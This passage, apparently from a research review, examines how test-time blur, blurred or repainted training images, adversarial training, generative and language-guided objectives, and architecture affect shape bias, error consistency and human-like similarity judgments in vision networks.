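Blurring lowered ViT-H-14's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human level, and raised its error consistency with people to 0.37. The lower accuracy alone cannot explain this gain, even though unequal accuracy limits error consistency. If the network had missed the extra 6% of images at random, its error consistency would have fallen to about 0.24, judging from the average accuracies. The blur must therefore have shifted its mistakes towards images that people also got wrong.

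Accuracy still limits how high a model's error consistency can be, so Wolff and colleagues calculated the maximum at each level of accuracy on this benchmark.

For each group of images, the researchers fixed the number of correct answers and assigned them to the images that would most increase average agreement with people, which were roughly the images most participants had recognized. They repeated this for every possible number of correct answers, then combined the groups and kept only the results that no other result beat on both accuracy and error consistency.

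The maximum was 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, much higher than the 0.43 that people reached with one another. An ideal set of answers can follow the majority on every image, while each person sometimes departs from it. A real model could hardly reach 0.674 without knowing how the participants had answered, but the figure shows that models have plenty of room to improve on the benchmark.

The trade-off also appeared in real networks. OpenCLIP models tended to have their highest error consistency when their accuracy was close to that of people. A designer who wants the most accurate network possible will therefore have to accept less human-like errors, at least by this measure.

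### Blur during training

Other researchers have instead blurred the training images and then tested the networks on sharp ones. This is harder for a network than having a filter at the input remove fine detail, because the network has to learn to rely on coarse structure even when the detail is available.

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained three versions of each of eight CNNs on ImageNet. The first version used only sharp images. The second used weak blur, modelled on how often objects are out of focus in everyday life, which left 69.4% of the images sharp. The third used blur levels of σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels equally often, to imitate the loss of resolution away from the centre of gaze.

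Weak blur raised shape bias only a little. With strong blur, the networks chose the shape over the texture more than 60% of the time, still much less often than people do. Their errors also became more consistent with people's, although Wolff and colleagues note that this consistency stayed well below 0.2. Three ViTs trained with blur became more shape-biased too.

Unlike Wolff and colleagues, Jang and Tong also compared the networks with brain recordings. CNNs trained with strong blur predicted activity in early visual areas better than ordinary CNNs did, both in people and in monkeys, even when the test images were sharp. In monkeys, the blur-trained CNNs had no advantage in the higher visual areas V4 and IT. Blur training also did not improve the ViTs' predictions of single-neuron activity in monkeys.

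Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, found little benefit in training CNNs on blurred images first and sharp ones later, an order that mimics how babies' vision develops. CNNs trained on both throughout were the most human-like, but this training hardly improved their recognition of global shape.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, had much more success with a fuller model of development. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and changed the training images to match, usually advancing two months in each pass through the data. The images gradually became sharper and more colourful. The researchers also removed any frequency whose strength was below a threshold, and lowered this threshold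 with age t (in months):

Tₜ = P_max β(1 − Cₜ) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the strength of the strongest frequency in the image, Cₜ is contrast sensitivity as a fraction of the adult level, and β and λ set the starting threshold and how fast it falls.

ResNet-50s trained in the ordinary way on ecoset, a set of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version tuned for shape reached a shape bias of 90%. Another version had a shape bias of 70% and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, at 65.0%, so a higher shape bias did not always reduce accuracy. These scores are medians over the 16 shape categories, which makes them hard to compare exactly with those from other studies.

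Lu and colleagues then tested each part of the procedure separately. Blur alone raised shape bias only from 34% to 41%, while the contrast threshold alone raised it to 73%. All three changes together raised it to 85%. They conclude that contrast sensitivity matters more than blur. But high frequencies are usually the weakest part of a photograph, so the contrast threshold also removes mostly fine detail. Unlike blur, it keeps strong fine patterns and removes weak coarse ones, and the experiment does not show how much of the gain depends on that difference.

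In this study, shape bias was lower when the researchers applied the same changes in random order than when they followed the natural sequence. The results might disagree with those of Yoshihara and colleagues because this study used a contrast threshold, which the earlier one did not, or because its schedule was much more gradual.

Eight other networks, six CNNs and two ViTs, also became substantially more shape-biased when trained with the developmental sequence, so the benefit evidently does not depend on convolution or attention. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) applies a similar sequence to networks that learn from videos without labels.

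The developmental networks also did better at naming simple shapes hidden in the layout of a scene, a test that used no cue-conflict images. The best developmental ResNet-50 named the shape in 36.2% of the pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 17.1% for the best ViT. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures named it in only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias on the cue-conflict test. The hidden shapes are probably easier to see when the scene is blurred, so the test may favour networks that rely on low frequencies. Lu and colleagues did not measure error consistency, so it remains unclear whether their networks fail on the same images as people.

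Wolff and colleagues argue that blurring images at test time matches human errors better than training on blurred images does, since a network trained on blur learns to cope with it in ways that people may not. But they compared very different networks. ViT-H-14 was trained on two billion captioned images, while Jang and Tong's networks were trained on ImageNet. A fair test would apply both methods to the same network.

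### The range of frequencies that networks use

A low-pass filter removes only high frequencies. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, tested 14 people and 76 networks across the whole frequency range. They added noise to grey, low-contrast photographs in one narrow frequency band at a time and measured how much it took to reduce accuracy to 50%. If a little noise was enough, the person or network needed the information in that band.

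People relied on a band of frequencies one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The networks' bands ranged from 2.30 octaves (about fivefold) for a ViT-Base to 5.98 octaves (more than sixtyfold) for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. Noise too coarse or too fine to bother people could therefore still disrupt the networks.

Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias, which the researchers measured as the share of shape answers among all images, not just those where the answer matched a cue. Band width explained 29% of the variation in shape bias, and width, position and overall noise sensitivity together explained 51%. But width is unlikely to be the direct cause. Adversarial training widened the band, yet it sharply raised ResNet-50's shape bias in Kim and colleagues' tests. Blur training also increased shape bias while making individual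 units in most of Jang and Tong's CNNs respond to a wider range of frequencies.

In Subramanian and colleagues' study, the human frequency band typically peaked at 28 to 56 cycles per image. Wolff and colleagues' best blur would largely remove those frequencies. The two studies may be compatible, because Subramanian and colleagues gave people unlimited time. But if people rely on such fine detail when they have more time, a filter that suits 200 milliseconds of viewing is not a general model of human vision.

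### Fixed filters modelled on the eye and brain

VOneNet builds early visual processing into the network itself by putting a layer modelled on V1, the first visual area of the cortex, in front of an ordinary CNN. According to *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023), this layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to small patches of stripes. The designers based the filters' sizes, orientations and frequencies on measurements of monkey neurons, and added random noise that grows with the strength of the response, as it does in real neurons. Training adjusts only the CNN behind this layer.

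*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) adds a model of the retina and the pathway to the cortex at the front of a CNN. The model's filters subtract the average of a wider area from the average of a small area at its center, and other steps adjust for local brightness and contrast. The researchers tested the retina and V1 layers, separately and together, on small photographs with noise, blur and other damage.

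Placed before a ResNet-18, the V1 layer raised accuracy on damaged images by 10.3% relative to the ordinary network, the retina layer by 12.7%, and both together by 18.1%. With a VGG-16, the gains were 2.8%, 13.7% and 20.7%, respectively. The V1 layer helped one CNN much more than the other, so the effect of even a fixed filter can depend on the architecture that follows it.

These are gains in robustness, and Piper and colleagues did not test whether the networks also became more like people. Subramanian and colleagues tested 76 networks, including a VOneNet, and all of them had a frequency band more than twice as wide as the human one. Copying the filters of V1 was therefore not enough to make the whole network use frequencies as people do.

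### Whether a filter is part of the architecture

A Gaussian blur is a convolution with fixed weights, so it can be treated as either image preprocessing or the network's first layer. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses one retina-like filter in both ways, first to prepare images for a CNN, then rewritten as a recurrent network and joined to the CNN in a single model.

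A filter's effect depends on when it is added. VOneNet's filters are in place during training, so they affect what the rest of the network can learn and count as both architecture and inductive bias. Wolff and colleagues added their blur after training, so it changed which of the network's existing features could influence an answer but not what the network had learned. Blur training changes the data and leaves the architecture as it is.

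The effect of blur is large enough to complicate comparisons of architectures. Blur raised ViT-H-14's shape bias by 36 points, while the largest gap between a ViT and its ConvNeXt counterpart in Vishniakov and colleagues' tests was 16. ResNet-101 scored 80% with blur, compared with 60% for ViT-H-14 without it, even though the ViT is far larger and was trained on far more images. Differences in input size or preparation that researchers regard as technical details could therefore change which architecture looks more human-like.

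A better comparison would test every network at the same range of blur levels and report accuracy alongside the other scores. Wolff and colleagues tested CNNs and ViTs at many blur levels, but those networks also differed in size, training data and objective, so their results cannot show how much a CNN and a ViT with the same training would differ if each were tested at its best blur level.

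## How training data and objective change the features learned

Blurring the training images is one of several ways to change what a network learns without changing its architecture. Some of the other methods have raised shape bias by 40 to 60 points. In some cases this was because the network recognized shapes better, and in others it was mainly because the network relied less on texture.

### Repainted photographs

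The repainted photographs that raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% make up the Stylized-ImageNet dataset. Geirhos and colleagues made it by using a style-transfer algorithm to give each ImageNet training photograph the colours and brushwork of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. One lemur might look like a watercolour and another like a mosaic. The process replaced the original textures while leaving the outlines mostly intact.

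The researchers used BagNets to check that small patterns were no longer enough to recognize the repainted pictures. When trained and tested on ordinary photographs, a BagNet limited to 9-pixel squares had the correct category among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time. With repainted pictures for both, this fell to 10.0%. ResNet-50, which can combine information from the whole image, fell from 92.9% to 79.0%. A BagNet with 33-pixel squares reached 48.9% on the repainted pictures, probably because pieces of outline that size remained useful.

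The features the network learned from repainted pictures also worked on ordinary photographs. Its top five guesses included the correct category for 82.6% of these photographs, although it had never trained on any. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on repainted pictures.

The cue-conflict images also come from style transfer, so the network might have become used to such pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tried to avoid this by using one algorithm for the training pictures and another for the test, but Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, still consider the two sets too similar. They trained a ResNet-34 on equal numbers of ordinary and repainted pictures, and its shape bias was 42.8%, compared with 21.2% for ordinary training. But its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches also rose, from 23.7% to 30.8%, so at least part of the gain extends to pictures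 that no algorithm had repainted.

Training on repainted images and training on blurred images seem to raise shape bias in different ways. The network trained on repainted images performed worse on blurred images than an ordinary ResNet-50 did, possibly because paintings contain a lot of fine detail. Its shape bias therefore cannot come from relying on coarse structure alone.

### Cropping, colour, noise and blur

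Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether less artificial changes to the photographs would also work. They first tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture. In one test, they used images of a large letter built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small ones. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet also learned it from fewer images. Letters are much simpler than photographed objects, but the result is evidence against the idea that convolution makes overall shape hard to learn.

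The usual training procedure may discourage networks from using shape. It cuts a random piece out of each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of the area, and enlarges it to full size. A small piece of an elephant photograph still contains skin but may include little of the outline, so texture is the more dependable clue. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the photograph instead, shape bias rose by 5 to 9 points in all four CNNs they tested.

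Distorting the colours, blurring the images or adding noise also raised shape bias. The table compares these changes with changes to the objective and architecture. The starting scores differ slightly because the researchers used separate baselines.

| Factor | Change | Shape bias before | Shape bias after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | random crops to centre crops | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Images | added colour distortion | 19.5% | 25.8% |
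| Images | added blur | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| Images | added noise | 19.5% | 30.7% |
| Images | all three, larger crops, stronger distortion and longer training | 19.5% | 62.2% |
| Objective | labels to guessing how far an image has been turned | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Objective | labels to matching altered copies of an image (Exemplar) | 21.9% | 14.4% |
| Objective and images | labels to SimCLR, a contrastive method with its own distortions | 21.9% | 37.0% |
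| Images | labels, with SimCLR's distortions added | 21.9% | 40.4% |
| Architecture | ResNet-50 to AlexNet | 21.9% | 29.8% |
| Architecture | convolution to local attention in ResNet-50 | 23.2% | 20.2% |

The combined changes raised the share of all cue-conflict images that the network named by shape from 11.7% to 38.3%, and lowered the share it named by texture from 48.4% to 23.3%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

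SimCLR's 15-point gain in shape bias came from its distorted training images, though it could easily be mistaken for an effect of the objective. A network trained with labels on images distorted in the same way scored even higher.

Hermann and colleagues concluded that the training images matter most. Their evidence is strong for CNNs, but the comparison somewhat favours the images. The 43-point gain came from combining several changes to the images, whereas they tested each change of objective or architecture alone. Individually, the image changes had effects of about 6 to 11 points, similar to the effect of replacing ResNet-50 with AlexNet. The attention network also let each position attend only to a small neighbourhood, so the experiment provides little evidence about the global attention of a ViT.

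The researchers also looked for shape information inside ordinary, texture-biased networks. Without changing the networks, they trained linear classifiers on their internal responses to cue-conflict images, one to identify the shape and another the texture. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. Classifiers using AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified 77.9% of the shapes and 65.6% of the textures, while those using ResNet-50's last convolutional layer identified 66.2% of the shapes and 80.9% of the textures.

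Both networks therefore contained much information about shape, but it rarely determined their answers. Some of it was lost in the last steps, and in ResNet-50 shape became harder to recover after the final averaging step. Texture bias thus depends both on which features a network has learned and on how it uses them.

### Shortcuts in the training images

Texture is a very good clue to ImageNet's categories. Geirhos and colleagues cite earlier work in which a linear classifier was almost as accurate as a full CNN when given only the correlations between the CNN's filters, the same statistics that style transfer copies as texture. The choice of categories may be part of the reason, because ImageNet includes many dog breeds with similar outlines but different coats.

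Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Relying on texture is one example. Any network can pick it up from the training photographs, so both CNNs and ViTs can learn it, as their similar errors on sketches suggested.

The shortcut a network learns depends on the network as well as the images. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity (how well it indicates the category) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They created artificial datasets with two features and varied both properties. Networks relied too much on the more available feature even when the other one was more predictive. The researchers regard this as a basic property of deep nonlinear networks. Architecture could therefore affect which shortcut a network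 learns by making some features easier to extract, and two networks would share a shortcut only if both could extract it easily.

Malhotra and colleagues provide the main evidence that training data cannot fully explain the difference between networks and people. They had people and CNNs learn to classify new objects. People kept relying on shape or colour even when another feature predicted the category better, whereas CNNs did not, even after pretraining had given them a shape bias. The researchers infer that people have an inductive bias towards certain features, rather than learning whichever ones predict best.

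This shows that people keep their preference for shape despite new evidence, but not where the preference came from. Adults have spent decades looking at objects, so earlier experience could have produced it. If a CNN loses its preference for shape as soon as a new task rewards something else, a high shape score after pretraining does not mean that it will learn new categories as people do.

### Adversarial training

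Adversarial training alters each image in whatever small way most increases the network's error at that stage of training. Formally, it looks for the weights θ that minimize

E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all changes δ of size at most ε

where x is the image, y its label and L the loss. The limit ε keeps the changes small, usually too small for a person to notice.

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that these CNNs develop smooth filters, which block noise in individual pixels. Smooth filters should also weaken fine texture, and shape bias does rise. In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023) tested whether the effect extends to XCiT, a family of transformers. The table gives the percentage of images that people and two networks of similar size named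 correctly. For cue-conflict images, only naming the shape counts as correct.

| Images | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, adversarial | XCiT | XCiT, adversarial | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | 17.4% | 43.1% | 25.6% | 46.8% | 77.6% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 58.8% | 61.9% | 63.8% | 75.3% |
| Edge drawings | 23.8% | 25.6% | 37.5% | 31.9% | 87.1% |
| Sketches | 61.3% | 60.5% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 91.6% |
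| Reduced contrast | 83.6% | 29.3% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 66.1% |

Adversarial training helped both ResNet-50 and the transformer XCiT name the shape in cue-conflict images, and it narrowed XCiT's lead from about 8 points to 4. It also removed XCiT's advantage in error consistency with people. XCiT had led by 0.195 to 0.179, but after adversarial training it scored 0.241 and ResNet-50 scored 0.247. The lead before adversarial training may not have been due to architecture, since XCiT was also 6 points more accurate on ordinary photographs.

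ResNet-50 also became better at silhouettes, but adversarial training helped little or did harm on the other image types in the table. Both networks recognized sketches about as well as before, and XCiT became worse at edge drawings. Kihara and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in ResNet-34. Adversarial training gave it a shape bias of 57.2%, the highest of the nine versions they compared, but its accuracy fell from 23.7% to 21.3% on sketches, from 41.4% to 29.8% on photographs reduced to pure black and white, and from 10.8% to 4.4% on edge drawings. Its accuracy on silhouettes stayed at 3.3%.

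These results are compatible if adversarial training mainly makes the network rely less on texture. In a cue-conflict image, texture competes with shape, so a network that relies less on texture classifies more images by shape. A sketch or an edge drawing has no misleading texture, so the network gains nothing, and filters that smooth away fine detail may even blur the lines. This explanation also fits the finding that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 recognized both outlines and surface patterns less well than an ordinary one.

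The silhouette results still conflict, since ResNet-50 gained more than 10 points and ResNet-34 gained nothing. The tests differed greatly in difficulty. ResNet-50 sorted silhouettes of clearly photographed objects into 16 categories, while ResNet-34 chose among 1,000 categories for silhouettes that software had cut out of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on the harder test was around 3%, so it could easily have failed to show an improvement.

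Kim and colleagues argue that adversarial training does not directly teach a network to perceive shape or texture, so there is no reason to expect a valid test to show a shift towards shape. That is reasonable for a test of how well networks recognize shape, but the cue-conflict test measures which cue they prefer, and adversarial training does shift that preference towards shape.

### Between labelling images and modelling them

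Ordinary classifiers learn which label goes with an image, while generative models learn which images are likely to occur. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* describes eleven versions of one CNN, a Wide ResNet, trained with different mixtures of these two objectives. The design relies on the fact that a classifier's scores can serve both purposes. If f_y(x) is the network's score for category y on image x, then

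p(y | x) = exp f_y(x) / Σₖ exp fₖ(x)

p(x) ∝ Σₖ exp fₖ(x)

The relative sizes of the scores give the probability of each label, and their combined size gives the probability of the image itself. Training maximizes

α c log p(x) + (1 − α) log p(y | x)

where α sets the share of the generative objective and c keeps the two parts at a comparable strength. With α = 0 the network is an ordinary classifier, and with α = 1 it is purely generative.

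The network matched people best at intermediate values of α, but the best mixture depended on the measure. Its importance maps were closest to human click maps at about 0.3, its error consistency with people peaked at around 0.5 to 0.6, and its uncertainty about ambiguous pictures was most human-like at 0.8.

Shape bias, by contrast, rose steadily with α to nearly 70%. The researchers include it among the measures that favour a mixture, but they had to leave out the purely generative network because its untrained classifier answered essentially at random. The data therefore show that more generative training raised shape bias, but not that too much lowered it again.

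The researchers' explanation is that a classifier can reduce its loss by using local texture, whereas a generative model has to assign a high probability to images that make sense as a whole. They tested this by gradually altering cue-conflict images to make them more probable according to each network. This raised shape bias further when α was 0.3 or more, but hardly affected the ordinary classifier. To save computation, all the ImageNet versions worked on images compressed by a separate pretrained network. Compression may have removed some texture, but every version used the same compression, so it cannot explain the rise in shape bias with α.

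### Captions, descriptions and prompts

Image-text training is harder to separate from its data, because a model such as CLIP learns from different images as well as a different objective. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, used language without changing the images. One of their methods takes a written description of each category and has a pretrained language model, which stays fixed, convert it into a vector. The image network then minimizes

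L = L_class + (λ / N²) ‖S_image − S_text‖²

L_class is the standard classification loss, N is the number of images in a batch, and λ sets the weight of the language term. S_image records how similar the network's features are for each pair of images, and S_text does the same for the descriptions of their categories. If the descriptions of a wolf and a dog are similar, for example, the language term pushes the network to give wolves and dogs similar features.

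On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, this kind of guidance shifted networks towards shape. It also weakened a shortcut unrelated to texture. In one set of training photographs, nearly all the women and almost none of the men were blonde, so hair colour was a good clue to gender. An ordinary network classified 27.7% of non-blonde women correctly. Adding descriptions raised this to 47.7%, and passing the image features through part of a language model raised it to 53.8%. The objective can therefore affect which shortcut a network learns from the same images.

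The gain in ordinary accuracy depended heavily on the architecture. On 100 ImageNet categories, descriptions raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.5% to 80.6%, but raised a ViT's only from 54.8% to 56.2%. The ViT was poorly suited to such a small dataset, so the difference may be due more to the amount of data than to attention.

Users can influence which cue a vision-language model relies on without further training. These models join a vision encoder, often CLIP's ViT, to a large language model that answers questions about the picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed cue-conflict images to a range of these models and asked them to pick one of the 16 categories. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% and was mostly higher than that of a large CLIP ViT used on its own, which was roughly 60%.

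The researchers then changed the question, for instance by asking for the "primary shape" in the image. They also had another language model write new prompts, using the measured effect of each one to guide the next. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. Moving models towards texture was generally easier than towards shape. The search used the test images, so the same prompts might have a smaller effect on new images.

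No prompt can recover information that the vision encoder has discarded. But the encoders evidently passed on both shape and texture cues, and the language model strongly influenced which one determined the answer. The complete models' shape bias differed from that of their encoders by −9.5 to +7.4 points. Gavrikov and colleagues examined the answer probabilities in three models and found that each nearly always assigned almost all the probability to one option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable answers for only 17.7% of the images. The encoder is therefore not the only reason prompts could not push shape bias closer to the human level.

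Instructions also change people's shape bias. In the original cue-conflict experiments, it fell from 96% to about 70% when researchers told participants to name the texture and ignore the shape. This 26-point drop is close to InternVL-Chat's 23-point range. Shape bias thus depends partly on how an observer interprets the task, so comparisons between people and models need equally neutral questions.

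### The same training in different architectures

Hermann and colleagues' experiments suggest that the direction of a training objective's effect may carry over from one architecture to another better than its size. Training networks to predict how far an image had been rotated raised shape bias by 17 points in AlexNet and 10 in ResNet-50. The Exemplar objective left AlexNet's shape bias unchanged and lowered ResNet-50's by 7.5 points.

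Kihara and colleagues tried a more unusual kind of training on five CNNs. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so edges show up more reliably than surface texture. Other researchers had made an event version of ImageNet by showing its photographs on a monitor in front of such a camera. Kihara and colleagues took a network trained on these recordings as a teacher. A second network, the student, saw the ordinary photographs and learned both to name the object and to match the teacher's probabilities for the same picture:

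L = (1 − α) L_label + α T² L_teacher

L_label is the usual classification loss, and L_teacher measures the difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. The temperature T, set to 3, evens out the probabilities so that the student also learns which wrong answers have a relatively high probability under the teacher.

With α = 0.2, ResNet-34's shape bias rose from 21.2% to 37.5%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. Learning from the teacher alone (α = 1) raised shape bias to 48.7% but reduced accuracy to 53.5%. A teacher trained on edge drawings improved the student's recognition of sketches about as much as one trained on event recordings, but raised its shape bias only to 27.0%, so emphasizing edges did not produce the full effect on the cue-conflict test.

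Event training also moved VGG-16 and ConvNeXt towards shape, but the size of the shift is hard to compare because the published plots show results for individual categories without an overall score. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points for ConvNeXt, 10.7 for ResNet-50 and 13.1 for VGG-16. The training helped networks withstand very small adversarial changes to the pixels in 19 of 30 tests. Ten of the 11 failures came from ConvNeXt and RepLKNet, a CNN with filters up to 31 pixels wide.

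Kihara and colleagues suggest that the benefit shrinks as networks get larger. ConvNeXt and RepLKNet were the largest of the five, but they also have wider filters and more modern designs, so size may not be the reason. Each student also had a teacher with its own architecture, and the teachers' accuracy on event recordings ranged from 42% to 52%, so the students did not receive exactly the same training. All five were CNNs, so the experiment does not show how a ViT would respond.

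## Experiments that vary architecture, data and objective separately

The largest controlled comparisons of networks use two other measures: which objects a network treats as similar, and how well its internal responses predict brain activity. The training objective and images have affected the first measure more than architecture has. Architecture clearly affects how well untrained networks predict brain activity, but this effect shrinks as training goes on.

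### Odd-one-out accuracy

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared networks with 1.46 million human choices of the odd one out among three pictured objects. Nearly everyone would pick the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. Other researchers had collected the choices online from 5,301 people, using pictures from THINGS, a collection that covers 1,854 kinds of object.

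The researchers worked out each network's choices from its features. A network turns image i into a list of numbers, the vector xᵢ, and the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖)

If the cosine similarity is 0.7 for the cat and the dog, 0.2 for the cat and the candelabra, and 0.1 for the dog and the candelabra, then the cat and the dog are the closest pair and the candelabra is the network's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets for which the network's choice matches the human choice.

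Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. No network can reach 100%, because people disagree about many triplets. The highest achievable accuracy is 67.2%, estimated from 25 human answers to each of 1,000 triplets.

### Effects on judged similarity

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were hardly any better at matching human choices on triplets (a correlation of 0.10). The triplet format does not explain this weak correlation. When Muttenthaler and colleagues built triplets from the broad categories of CIFAR-100, so that the category determined the right answer, accuracy on these triplets had a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy.

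The table shows odd-one-out accuracy for some of the networks. The last column gives accuracy after a linear probe, an adjustment fitted to human choices.

| Network | Type | Training images | Objective | Unadjusted | After probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | ImageNet | labels, standard loss | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | ImageNet | labels, cosine loss | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | ImageNet | contrastive (SimCLR) | 47.3% | 56.4% |
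| ResNet-50 | CNN | ImageNet | self-supervised, non-contrastive (Barlow Twins) | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | ImageNet | solving jigsaw puzzles | 39.6% | 50.1% |
| Inception-v1 | CNN | ImageNet | labels, standard loss | 50.4% | 55.0% |
| NASNet-Large | CNN | ImageNet | labels, standard loss | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| ViT-Base | ViT | ImageNet | labels | 38.3% | 50.5% |
| ViT-Base | ViT | ImageNet-21k | labels | 44.6% | 56.5% |
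| ViT-G | ViT | JFT, about 3 billion | labels | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| CLIP ViT-Large | ViT | 400 million with captions | image-text contrastive | 46.7% | 60.6% |

The ResNet-50s differed by up to 13 points depending on their objective, and even small changes to the loss affected the score. A ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing, which stops a network from becoming fully certain of its answers, scored 45.8%. That was seven points below the one trained with the cosine loss, although both had an ImageNet accuracy of about 78%. Some of that gap may come from the test, which compares the angles between vectors, because the cosine loss trains a network to separate categories by angle.

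Architecture made almost no difference to how well 16 CNNs trained with the same recipe picked the odd one out. NASNet-Large was seven points more accurate than Inception-v1 on ImageNet but only 1.3 points better on the odd-one-out task. The comparison included no ViTs, so the result may not apply to them.

The ViTs trained only on ImageNet did much worse than most CNNs, at 37% to 42%. Attention may not be the cause, because the training recipes differed and ImageNet is a small dataset for training a ViT.

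### What a linear probe recovers

A network may contain the features that people use but give them the wrong weight. To check this, the researchers multiplied each image's vector by a matrix W and adjusted W to fit human choices. The probability that a and b are the most similar pair in the triplet i, j, k was

p(a, b) = exp(Sₐᵦ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

With the similarities in the earlier example, the cat and the dog would have a 46% probability of being the closest pair. If people chose that pair, training would change W to raise that probability. The researchers then tested the probe on triplets containing only objects it had not been fitted to.

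After probing, the 16 CNNs all scored between 55.0% and 56.1%, but ResNet-50s trained on the same labels with different losses still ranged from 49.9% to 56.7%. The objective therefore affects more than how well the features are weighted.

The CLIP models allow a closer comparison of CNNs and ViTs, because both kinds were trained on the same captioned images with the same objective. After probing, five CLIP ResNets scored between 59.9% and 61.1%, and three CLIP ViTs scored between 60.5% and 60.7%. This is the study's best evidence that convolution and attention lead to equally human-like similarities, at least when models are trained on 400 million images.

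The training images also mattered. Adding ImageNet-21k to ViT-Base's training raised its score by six points, with or without the probe, although a larger ViT showed no gain after probing. Ecoset's designers chose its categories to reflect the objects that matter to people, but a ResNet-50 trained on ecoset scored only 50.6% after probing. This was at least three points below the ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet labels with the same standard loss.

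Muttenthaler and colleagues used networks that others had already trained, so data and objective often changed together, as they did for CLIP. They reduced this problem by comparing subsets of networks that shared a training recipe. The main results also held for two other sets of human judgments, in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. More data alone may not close the remaining gap, because image-text models trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images all scored between about 60% and 61.5%.

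### Vision-language models and context

More recently, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had several vision-language models rate the similarity of pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9, as people had done. They compared the ratings with distances between the features of CLIP encoders and of ordinary classifiers, which included ResNets and ViTs. The vision-language models agreed best with people, followed by the CLIP encoders and then the classifiers.

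The models differed most on hue. The researchers arranged the rocks in an eight-dimensional space and compared each dimension with human ratings. On the red-green dimension, the correlation was 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 0.09 for a CLIP encoder and 0.01 for ResNet-50. But the vision-language models were instructed to judge visual similarity and the encoders were not, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of instructions. Rocks are also an unusual test because people judge them largely by surface rather than outline.

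A fixed set of distances cannot capture how human judgments change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. With a picture of a deer beside them, people pick the canoe as the odd one out, because the other two contain animals. The researchers trained a small add-on that changes the similarities according to the context picture. It raised odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15%, and it helped DINOv2, SigLIP and a label-trained ViT. Some apparent faults in a network's features may therefore come from how researchers compare them.

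### Predicting brain responses

To compare a network with the brain, researchers show the same images to both. They record the brain's responses with a scanner, with sensors around the head or, in monkeys, with electrodes. Then they try to predict each recording from a weighted sum of the network's units. With the network's responses in a matrix X and the recordings in Y, they look for the weights W that minimize

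‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term keeps the weights small, which limits overfitting. The score, often called an encoding score, is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to images not used in the fitting.

Conwell and colleagues (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, applied this approach to 72 networks and 16 regions of the human visual system. Even replacing convolution with attention had very little effect on how well a network predicted the brain scans. The training task had a clear effect, and networks trained to categorize objects or to learn without labels did relatively well. The predictions improved greatly when the weights were allowed to vary, and the improvement carried over to thousands of new images.

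The fitted weights therefore did not just capture noise. But flexible weights can still hide differences between networks, because the regression can put most of its weight on a few features that the network hardly uses to classify objects.

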